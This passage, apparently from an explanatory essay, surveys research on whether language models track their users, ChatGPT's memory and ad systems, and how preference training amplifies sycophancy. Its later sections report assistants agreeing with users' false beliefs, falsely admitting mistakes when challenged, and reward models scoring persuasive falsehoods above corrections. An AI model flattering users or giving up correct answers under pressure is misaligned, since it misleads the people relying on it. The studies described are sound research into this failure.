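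This is encouraging but inconclusive. Word frequencies did much better on the opening message alone, scoring 86.4%. That is higher than the probe's score after the change of subject, so the model may have just retrieved telltale wording from that message. Attempts to steer the model's apparent picture of the user's belief did not reliably change its replies. The directions for different claims had little in common, which suggests that this small model had no general representation of "the user believes this". Larger models might have one, but the post doesn't test any.

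Real users also change their minds. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models could follow such changes in conversations between two characters. In one, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The six models scored between 35.7% and 63.3% overall on multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They were much better at naming what the customer believed now than what he had believed before. Many replies require only the current belief, but a chatbot explaining to the bakery owner why her new total is higher would need to refer to what she had previously left out. The models were mostly small or old, and newer ones may do better.

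### Having the model write the user's next message

Researchers can test whether a model anticipates its reader's reaction by having it continue the conversation in the reader's place. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) gave a model a question, let it answer, then inserted the marker that normally opens the user's turn and had the model continue from there. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the continuation was a "genuine follow-up", meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

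They tested 11 open models: eight from the Qwen3.5 family, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, and GLM-4.7. The questions came mainly from standard tests of mathematics, science and instruction-following. The table gives results for five of the models. "Most likely" means that the model always chose the most probable next token, and "sampled" means that it chose each token at random, in proportion to its probability.

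| Model | Maths answers correct | Follow-ups on maths: most likely | Follow-ups on maths: sampled | Follow-ups on science: most likely | Follow-ups on science: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
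| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% | 35.4% |

A model's skill at answering poorly predicts its skill at writing the user's response. The largest Qwen model was far better at mathematics than the smallest, but both almost never produced a genuine follow-up as their most likely text. Qwen models usually repeated the user's original question word for word. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated their own answer, and GLM-4.7 often began planning another answer as if it were still the assistant. When sampled, most models sometimes produced plausible user messages, but these were rarely the most probable output.

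When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of each answer to a maths problem, the rate at which GLM-4.7 wrote a genuine follow-up as the user rose from 1% to 55%. Many of these follow-ups asked for the rest of the answer. Ending the answer with a question such as "What do you think?" also raised the rate for some models. After one poem, GLM-4.7, writing as the user, complained that the poem was shorter than the requested 350 words. Both changes had little effect on the Qwen models.

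The questions partly explain the low rates. Few people reply to a correct answer in an arithmetic test, so there is little reaction to predict. Qwen3.5-2B produced genuine follow-ups to at most 2% of the science and instruction-following questions, but to 36.7% of real conversations about health.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then gave that model extra training designed to make it a better collaborator over several turns. The training adjusted only the assistant's replies and never rewarded the model for writing the user's part. They tried two methods:

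| | Maths answers correct | Follow-ups: instructions | Follow-ups: science | Follow-ups: health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Trained on example conversations | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

Learning from examples had the larger effect but made the model much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning had a smaller effect but also improved the model's mathematics. These results suggest that models are poor at writing the user's turn because ordinary post-training does little to train that skill. However, both methods exposed the model to conversations with several turns, which alone might account for some of the increase.

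The test measures something close to anticipation, but a follow-up can be relevant without being what the real user would have written, and Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't score the models on that. The model also writes the user's message only after finishing its own, so even an accurate prediction wouldn't show that the expected reaction had influenced the reply. A model that can't play the user convincingly might still word bad news gently because of how the user is likely to take it. Post-training teaches a model to write as the assistant, so its failures in the user's role may come more from having to play that role than from an inability to predict the user's reaction.

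### Could it all be learned patterns?

False-belief stories and their answers are common online. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that they are probably in most training data, and that a single success therefore proves little. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski. They want researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting a language model with a theory of mind, as researchers who study animals try to do.

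The objection is strong against high scores on familiar stories but weaker against the experiments on activations. Memorised answers to similar stories would not explain why the model said "beer" after Prakash and colleagues' swap, when both stories called for something else. Steele and colleagues also found that adjusting the activations that carry a belief the text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue") had much the same effect on a belief the model had to infer from what Anna had seen. The two kinds of text look quite different, so a shared mechanism is hard to explain as a collection of stock phrases.

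The model learned that mechanism from patterns in text too. If that alone disqualifies it, the objection is conceptual, and no experiment could answer it. But researchers can test a critic's claim that the model relies on surface wording.

Researchers haven't yet properly tested whether models track what their users believe. Suppose the bakery owner pastes in a two-page lease whose second page doubles the rent after a year. In one version she mentions that she has read only the first page, and in the other that she has read only the second. Nothing else differs between the versions. A model that tracks her beliefs should present the increase as news in the first version and treat it as familiar in the second. Researchers could then indicate what she has read less directly, for instance by having her mention that her printer ran out of ink after page one.

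If the replies still differed correctly, and copying the relevant activations from one version to the other changed how the model broke the news, the surface-wording explanation would be hard to defend. The critics would be right about that model if the difference disappeared as soon as she mentioned a printer. To show that the model also anticipates her reaction, researchers would have to find activations, present before it mentions the rent, that predict whether her next message will express surprise. They would then have to show that altering those activations changes the sentence about rent.

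## What products store about users and how it reaches the model

A model doesn't have to infer what its user thinks or wants if the product supplies a description. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* gives the example of a ChatGPT note recording, in plain English, that a user has a fear of failure, particularly about big career decisions. A stored note like this affects a reply only when the product puts it into the model's context.

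Claude and Gemini also have memory features. The details below apply to ChatGPT, and other products may differ in what they keep and what users can delete.

### How a remark becomes a note

The bakery owner asks ChatGPT to fix only the spelling in her menu and not to criticize it. ChatGPT saves her message in her chat history, which stays in her account until she deletes it. It may also save the request as a note, depending partly on which of two memory systems she uses.

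The older system, called saved memories, dates from April 2024. During a conversation, the model can write a short sentence such as "User dislikes criticism" and send it to a tool named "bio", which saves it to a list separate from the chat. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes this system as relying on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 entries from data donated by 80 people and found that only 84 followed a message with wording like "remember" or "store". Even in the conversations that produced these entries, only about one message in eleven triggered one.

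The newer system, which OpenAI calls dreaming, goes through many past chats in the background and writes a summary of the user, which it keeps revising. For example, a line about going to Singapore in July should become a line about having gone there once the month has passed. A first version supplemented saved memories from April 2025, and in June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a version that it considers good enough to work without them. No single message has to trigger a note. The process might drop the bakery owner's outburst if she later asks for blunt feedback, or it might treat the outburst as typical of her.

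The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the notes in the donated data, and it found at least one mental state in 52% of them. Of those, 73% contained a desire, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. "Desire" covers ordinary preferences, presumably including a liking for short answers, so the 52% figure makes the notes sound more intimate than they are. About 35% of the participants had health information saved, which is more troubling because OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive details unless asked. The 35% figure is rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on what legally counted as personal data.

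Most of the notes had some basis in what the user had typed. The study reports that 84% are directly grounded in the user's words, but this appears to be the average share of a note's words that occur somewhere in the user's history, so a false note could easily score well. A more informative measure is GPT-4o's rating of whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system saved "User likes Nirvana," which is probably true, though the user never said so. Some of the unsupported notes came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to, so the share with no basis at all may be smaller. All of these notes come from the older system, and the new summaries may be better or worse.

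### How the note gets back into a reply

By late 2026, ChatGPT could draw on several sources besides saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, in which users describe how ChatGPT should respond. The system looks for relevant material when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of these sources for every reply. It then adds the material it selects to the context with the new message.

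The model then processes the note like any other text. Unless the product also retrieves the March conversation, the model's input doesn't show that the note is based on one bad evening. A note can also affect the answer indirectly, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search and then draw on the results.

A note can appear in the settings without having affected a particular reply. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that a system may never retrieve a stored preference, or may retrieve it and produce the same response anyway. They also describe designs that don't use readable notes. One compresses a record of 50 user events into 16 lists of numbers that go straight into the model, and a user could not check those the way she can check a sentence. They also found that an agent's choices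 can reveal what it retains about its user.

OpenAI's examples show how much a stored record can change an answer. In one, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, and recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI presumably chose an example that shows the feature at its best, but the question is the same in both cases, so the stored record probably explains the difference.

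### What deleting a note does and doesn't do

A note stops influencing replies once the product can no longer insert it. Saved memories and chats are stored separately, so the note may survive if the bakery owner deletes only the March conversation. If she deletes only the note, the system may draw on the conversation again. OpenAI advises deleting both, along with any file or connected source that contains the same information. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

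Some of the other controls do less than a user might expect:

- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but leaves the source in place. A reply could presumably still be gentle because of a dislike of criticism that it never mentions.
- The memory summary is an overview and may omit things that ChatGPT can draw on. Reading it can't confirm that nothing else is there.
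- Switching memory off leaves past chats in the history. If the user switches it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

None of these controls affects what the model can infer from the current conversation.

### Four uses of the same chats

A company can use the same chat log for at least four purposes, only some of which require a language model to represent the user who wrote it.

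| Use | What happens to the chats | Does a language model represent the reader? | Main control for a ChatGPT user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalising later replies | The system turns them into notes or retrieves parts of them for a new context | Often, both when writing the note and when answering with it | Memory settings; deleting notes and chats |
| Choosing advertisements | The ad system matches them to advertisers' offers | Not necessarily, since matching topics could be enough | Ad settings; an ad-free plan |
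| Training later models | The company pools them with other users' chats to change the weights | It needn't represent this user at all | The "Improve the model for everyone" setting |
| Safety or legal review | Software or people examine them for danger or evidence | Only if a model does the examining or uses the result in a reply | Memory settings don't switch off safety uses |

When the training setting is on, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. The note about criticism could therefore become training material, along with the ratings users give to replies. Deleting the note later would keep it out of future contexts but wouldn't by itself change a model OpenAI had already trained. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, enterprise and education accounts.

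For safety purposes, OpenAI also reserves the right to use limited context from a user's chats in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off. If the system carried a sign of danger from an earlier conversation into a new one, the model would have information about the user that no personalisation setting controls.

A company can also infer things about a user without involving the chat model. OpenAI estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, partly to avoid showing ads to minors. It uses signals such as the stated age, the account's age, the usual times of use and the general topics discussed. It could make this estimate even if the chat model's activations did not represent the user's age. Participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* obtained their logs through a European right to a copy of their personal data, and anyone who reads such a log will learn a good deal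 about its owner without needing a model.

### How OpenAI chooses ads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" for ChatGPT in May 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, on its free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said in a statement about the test that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, among other things.

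According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses ads based on the current conversation, what the user seems to want from it, the ad's text and the page it links to, and whom the advertiser chose to target. Advertisers also supply "context hints", which are descriptions of conversations where a product might be relevant, according to OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*. When several ads qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which one appears. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, memory, and the user's record of hiding or engaging with ads. If it is off, the system does not use these but still uses the current conversation, so a baker who asks about ovens may see an ad for ovens either way.

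OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), its EU privacy policy relies on the user's consent for personalised ads. Generic ads need no consent and use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalised ads begin. Free users can avoid all ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools.

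According to OpenAI, ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, because they run on separate systems and the chat model can't see them unless a user shares one with it. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, not chats or memories. Hindustan Times noted in January that nobody had independently verified the company's claims. If they are true, the ad system's profile of a user doesn't reach the chat model. Information can still pass from the chat to the ad system, because the signals for personalised ads include the current chat with its "personalized model responses". A note about the bakery could shape a reply, which could then help select an ad.

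A well-targeted ad doesn't prove that a chat prompted it. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that advertisers can upload lists of customers' e-mail addresses or phone numbers and restrict a campaign to people on them, provided that at least 25,000 match. The bakery owner might have seen the oven ad partly because she ordered from the supplier two years ago. Matching her e-mail address to a list doesn't require a language model or any knowledge of what she believes or wants.

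### What people think of inferences about them

Most of these controls deal with stored facts, but a system can also infer things the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for help with an e-mail requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her job or her relationship with her manager, but a model could make a plausible guess at all three.

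To find out how people react to such guesses, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that lists facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history, then generates inferences with links to the messages behind them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the results for their own histories. Each then rated about twelve inferences on five-point scales, giving 215 ratings in total. Participants picked half of the inferences themselves, and the other half were those the tool scored as most sensitive among the rest.

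The participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort with the inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average and considered 77% of them accurate. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. Inferences that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, which suggests that people objected partly to the surprise. Of the 166 inferences they judged accurate, participants considered 23 not useful for the system to know. One woman complained, "I only asked you one time," because the tool had inferred a habit from a single request.

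Participants' average comfort varied widely with who would use the inference. It was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants were also less comfortable with inferences about some subjects than others, rating the company's use of inferences about their interests at 4.17 but about their relationships at 3.11.

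These averages come from 18 people, all in the United States and most of them daily users of language models, so they may not hold for the public. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may never have made them. The question about advertising combined a recipient with a purpose, so the answers can't separate dislike of advertisers from dislike of targeting. OpenAI says that it chooses the ads itself and passes no personal details to advertisers. People may or may not find that more acceptable than the arrangement they rated.

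### A reply that fits, and a memory that is off

A reply that fits the user is much stronger evidence of a stored record when it includes a specific detail than when it only has a sympathetic tone. For example, if ChatGPT names a camera that the user hasn't mentioned in the conversation, a stored record is by far the best explanation.

A reply that fits badly can be more revealing. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore, which his question didn't suggest, because the old memory system still had that as his location. ChatGPT may also display "Sources" under a reply, with links to the chats, memories or files that contributed to it. These links can confirm that the system used a record, but OpenAI warns that they may not show every factor, so the system may also have used records that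 aren't listed.

Even when memory is off, a model can learn about a user from the message she has just written. If she returns to an old conversation, the context also includes its earlier messages. Custom instructions are separate from memory, and anything she has written there about herself can inform a reply.

ChatGPT's closest option to a fresh start is a temporary chat in the "Unpersonalized" setting, which uses no existing memories, custom instructions or plugins and creates no new memories. OpenAI's exception for rare safety cases still applies. If the bakery owner pastes her late-night message into such a chat, the note from March does not affect the answer. The model can still read about her lost sleep and see her hopeful phrasing, as well as her name if she signs the message.

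## How training on ratings shapes replies to everyone

A temporary chat keeps the note from March out of the context, but the reply still comes from weights that OpenAI set before the bakery owner wrote her message. If raters preferred encouraging answers, how much that affects her reply and everyone else's depends on how preference optimisation turns raters' choices into changes in the weights, and the mathematics is simple enough to check on a pocket calculator.

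### From a rater's choice to a score

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does. It doesn't. The model writes two replies, one agreeing with her and one correcting her, and a rater picks the one they think is better. The company training the model collects many such choices on different prompts.

Picking a winner doesn't show how good either reply is. Developers therefore use the choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and produces a single score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of doing this, the chance that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

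P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the same function that turns a probe's total into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time. If one scores 0.5 higher, they should choose it 62% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. So if 62% of raters preferred the reply that confirmed the mistake about muscle, its score should end up 0.5 higher than the other reply's.

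### From a score to different replies

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The reward model only approximates raters' judgement, and a chatbot that chased the score without limit could end up exploiting its errors. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally a base model that has already learned from example answers:

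average score − (1/β) × D(new model ‖ starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Holmov and colleagues used, applied here to the two models' probabilities for each reply. A larger β makes the training stronger by reducing the weight of the penalty.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the model that maximises this objective exactly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For each prompt, one multiplies the starting probability of every reply by exp(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

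π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting probability, π is the new one, and Z is the total before rescaling.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about muscle 40% of the time and corrects her 60% of the time, and that agreement scores 1.0 and correction 0.5. With β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.4 × e¹, or about 1.09, and correction has a weight of 0.6 × e^0.5, or about 0.99. After rescaling, the model agrees 52% of the time (1.09/2.08). With β = 4, the weights are 21.8 and 4.4, and agreement rises to 83%.

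Training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. The raters in this example preferred agreement by 62% to 38%, but at β = 10 the trained model would agree 99% of the time.

Much depends on how often the starting model agreed:

| Agreement before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 83% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 13% |

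A model that is nearly certain of the facts about muscle and fat rarely agrees with the mistake before this training. Because the training multiplies that small chance of agreeing, the model's certainty protects it well against weak training but less well against strong training.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so real training only approximates this solution. Outsiders also can't tell what value of β would describe ChatGPT. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

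### What decides whether agreement rises

Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that covers any measurable feature of a reply, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. If g is the feature, then for a given prompt:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive if replies with more of the feature tend to have a larger exp(βr), and negative if they tend to have a smaller one. When g is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and each kind of reply has a single score, the covariance is the share of agreeing replies times the share of correcting replies times the difference in exp(βr). In the first example this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1.65), or about 0.26. Dividing by 2.08 gives 0.124, which is the rise from 40% to 52%. For the model that started at 2%, the product of the shares is about a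 twelfth as large.

Weak training increases agreement if and only if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections average 0.3, so weak training increases agreement. By β = 1, however, the few corrections that score 3 outweigh the many that score 0, and agreement falls below its starting level.

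A similar result holds for best-of-N, a method in which the model writes N replies and the system returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N does not change the model's weights, but a larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

### Where the bias could come from

The optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters' choices between a reply that agrees with a false belief and a reply that corrects it. For each such pair, they take P, the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply, and average its log-odds:

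B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, agreeing replies get a higher average score exactly when B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, where it is absurd. Agreement then gets 54% of the votes overall, but B is about −0.1 because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

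B doesn't measure a bias towards one side of an argument. Raters might favour replies that agree with the user, whether the user thinks a tax is too high or too low. A company could balance its training data between the two opinions and still end up with a chatbot that flatters people on both sides.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. A rater who thinks that muscle turns into fat will prefer the reply that confirms it. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it. It would apply to the thumbs-up button, since the person who clicks it usually wrote the prompt.

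### Why none of this requires a picture of the reader

The reward model receives a prompt and a reply. The formula has no term for who the user is, what she already knows, or how she will feel when she reads the answer. A language model could earn a high reward by representing its user in detail or merely by learning to praise business plans.

Agreeing with users requires a little more of a model than praising them. To agree with people who hold opposite views, it has to identify the view each message expresses. If the user writes "I think it does", the model can get the view from that sentence alone. Training can also teach a model to treat particular users differently, or leave it with wrong assumptions about what they want, but neither follows from the formula alone.

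The raters are missing from the formula too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what happens when raters disagree and the reward model isn't told who made which choice. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method then ranks replies by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all n replies b, so a reply's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another reply. The count measures how often raters choose a reply but can miss how much that choice matters to them.

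Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer a warm reply to the bakery owner and would give it 6 out of 10, against 5 for a frank one. The other 20% have lost money in a business of their own, and would give the frank reply 10 and the warm one 0. The frank reply has the higher average, 6.0 against 4.8. But if every rater always picks the reply they prefer, the warm reply wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Real raters are less consistent, especially when their preference is weak, so some information about how strong preferences are probably reaches the reward model.

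Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of the customers who rate it come from well-off families and don't need information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on the customers' ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often to everyone. Most students get slightly more relevant answers, but poorer ones may not find out how they could afford college. Pooling the ratings removes the ample information they contained about what different people needed.

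Siththaranjan and colleagues propose preserving some of that information with a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. When they trained one on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, its estimates showed that the two sets conflicted, although the training data didn't label which set each rating came from. A wide range could indicate to a developer that raters disagree about a reply, but it wouldn't show which opinion the next user holds.

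*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user's ratings can change a trained model's replies to everyone, even when those ratings are pooled with other users'.

### What raters have actually preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did much to connect sycophancy to ratings. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five tended to adapt their answers to the user's opinion. The assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. Accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2, when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their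 analysis, even though they could name the real poet when asked.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Its influence was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal.

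Agreeing with somebody who is right isn't sycophantic, so a general preference for agreement could be partly healthy. Researchers at Meta separated the two in October 2026. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply endorsed them. They applied this to 41,783 examples from three sets of ratings. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

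| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets. Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with claims that deserved it, which weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. But the sets differ a good deal. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, voters strongly favoured replies that endorsed invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly favoured replies that did not.

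Chatbot Arena's voters usually wrote the prompts themselves, so its figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions. This is only weak evidence, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including the instructions to raters and the models that wrote the replies.

A weak preference in the ratings can still have a strong effect on the model. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the comparisons that weren't tied. If a reward model turned that into a score difference of 0.35, training with β = 4 would raise agreement from 40% to about 73%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 59% includes agreement with valid claims as well as false ones. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the two can be hard to separate in training too. Ratings that reward agreement with people who are right may teach a model to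 agree with people in general.

### What reward models do with those preferences

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, on prompts in which a user asked a question and added a doubtful guess or an objection. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

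They then had another model answer the same questions and used best-of-N, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer where it favoured correction. The model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

The match between the scores and the direction of the change is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30–40% figure is less certain. To get agreeing replies, the researchers instructed the model to support the user and never to acknowledge that the user could be wrong. These replies may have sounded more confident or encouraging than the corrections, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. Companies also use private reward models, often much larger, which could perform better or worse.

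Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of the reward model used to train Claude 2 and found mixed results. When they sampled several replies from an earlier Claude model and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling), the replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives high scores to many qualities, including agreement, so the outcome depends on which qualities training brings out.

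Companies also use language models to rate replies against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether innocent-looking criteria could reward agreement. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write criteria for each without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong about the facts. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model to emphasise it and another to do the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values.

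Three points is a small difference, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce one. Criteria for randomly chosen values pushed in both directions. The experiment shows that replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem by itself, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in real training.

### When raters can't tell who is right

Raters may also reward a wrong answer because it is convincing. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, showed crowd-workers two replies to someone who believed it. One reply explained why the belief was wrong, and the other defended it. The researchers made the defence as persuasive as they could by generating 4,096 attempts and using a reward model to select the best. The crowd-workers were judging replies to someone else and couldn't look anything up.

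The crowd-workers usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Claude 2's reward model also became less reliable, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive falsehood above a helpful correction almost half the time. When the correction included no explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

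Sharma and colleagues also told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception with it, and used Claude 2's reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often selected a sycophantic reply when an honest one was available.

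This problem is separate from raters' fondness for agreement, because an impartial rater could make the same errors. A rater who knows nothing about commercial leases might choose the confident reply that overlooks the bakery owner's rent because it reads better. Asking raters to be stricter about flattery wouldn't help much, but giving them time, expertise or a search engine might.

### Whether models agree before anyone rates them

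If ratings were the only cause of sycophancy, base models shouldn't show it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts a disagreement among researchers about whether they do. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large base models already sided with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. The result was surprising because nothing in the prompt indicated that the assistant would share the user's views. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found them at most very slightly sycophantic. Only some of OpenAI's later models, which had further training, clearly agreed with the user.

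Both results could be right, because online discussions include many conversations between like-minded people and many arguments, and companies train their base models on different selections of text. But later studies also disagreed, variously tracing sycophancy to the base model, to training on examples and to preference optimisation.

Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to a problem of measurement. Studies usually count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how much the user's claim influences the model and on how sure the model was beforehand. To separate the two, they measure the log-odds of the model's own answer a against the suggested answer s, before and after the user makes the suggestion:

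push = log(p₀(a) / p₀(s)) − log(p(a) / p(s))

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and a wrong one 30%, while its post-trained version gives them 80% and 10%. A user's suggestion then makes the wrong answer four times as likely, relative to the right one, in both models. The base model changes its answer, because it initially rated the right answer only about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. The post-trained model keeps its answer, because its initial ratio was 8. Counting changed answers would make the post-trained model look less easily influenced, when it was only more confident to begin with.

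They applied this to 13 versions of open models from five families, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. Post-training changed the strength of these effects but not the ranking of sources. This looks more like learning from text than seeking approval, since a document that attributes an answer to a professor often goes on to treat it as correct.

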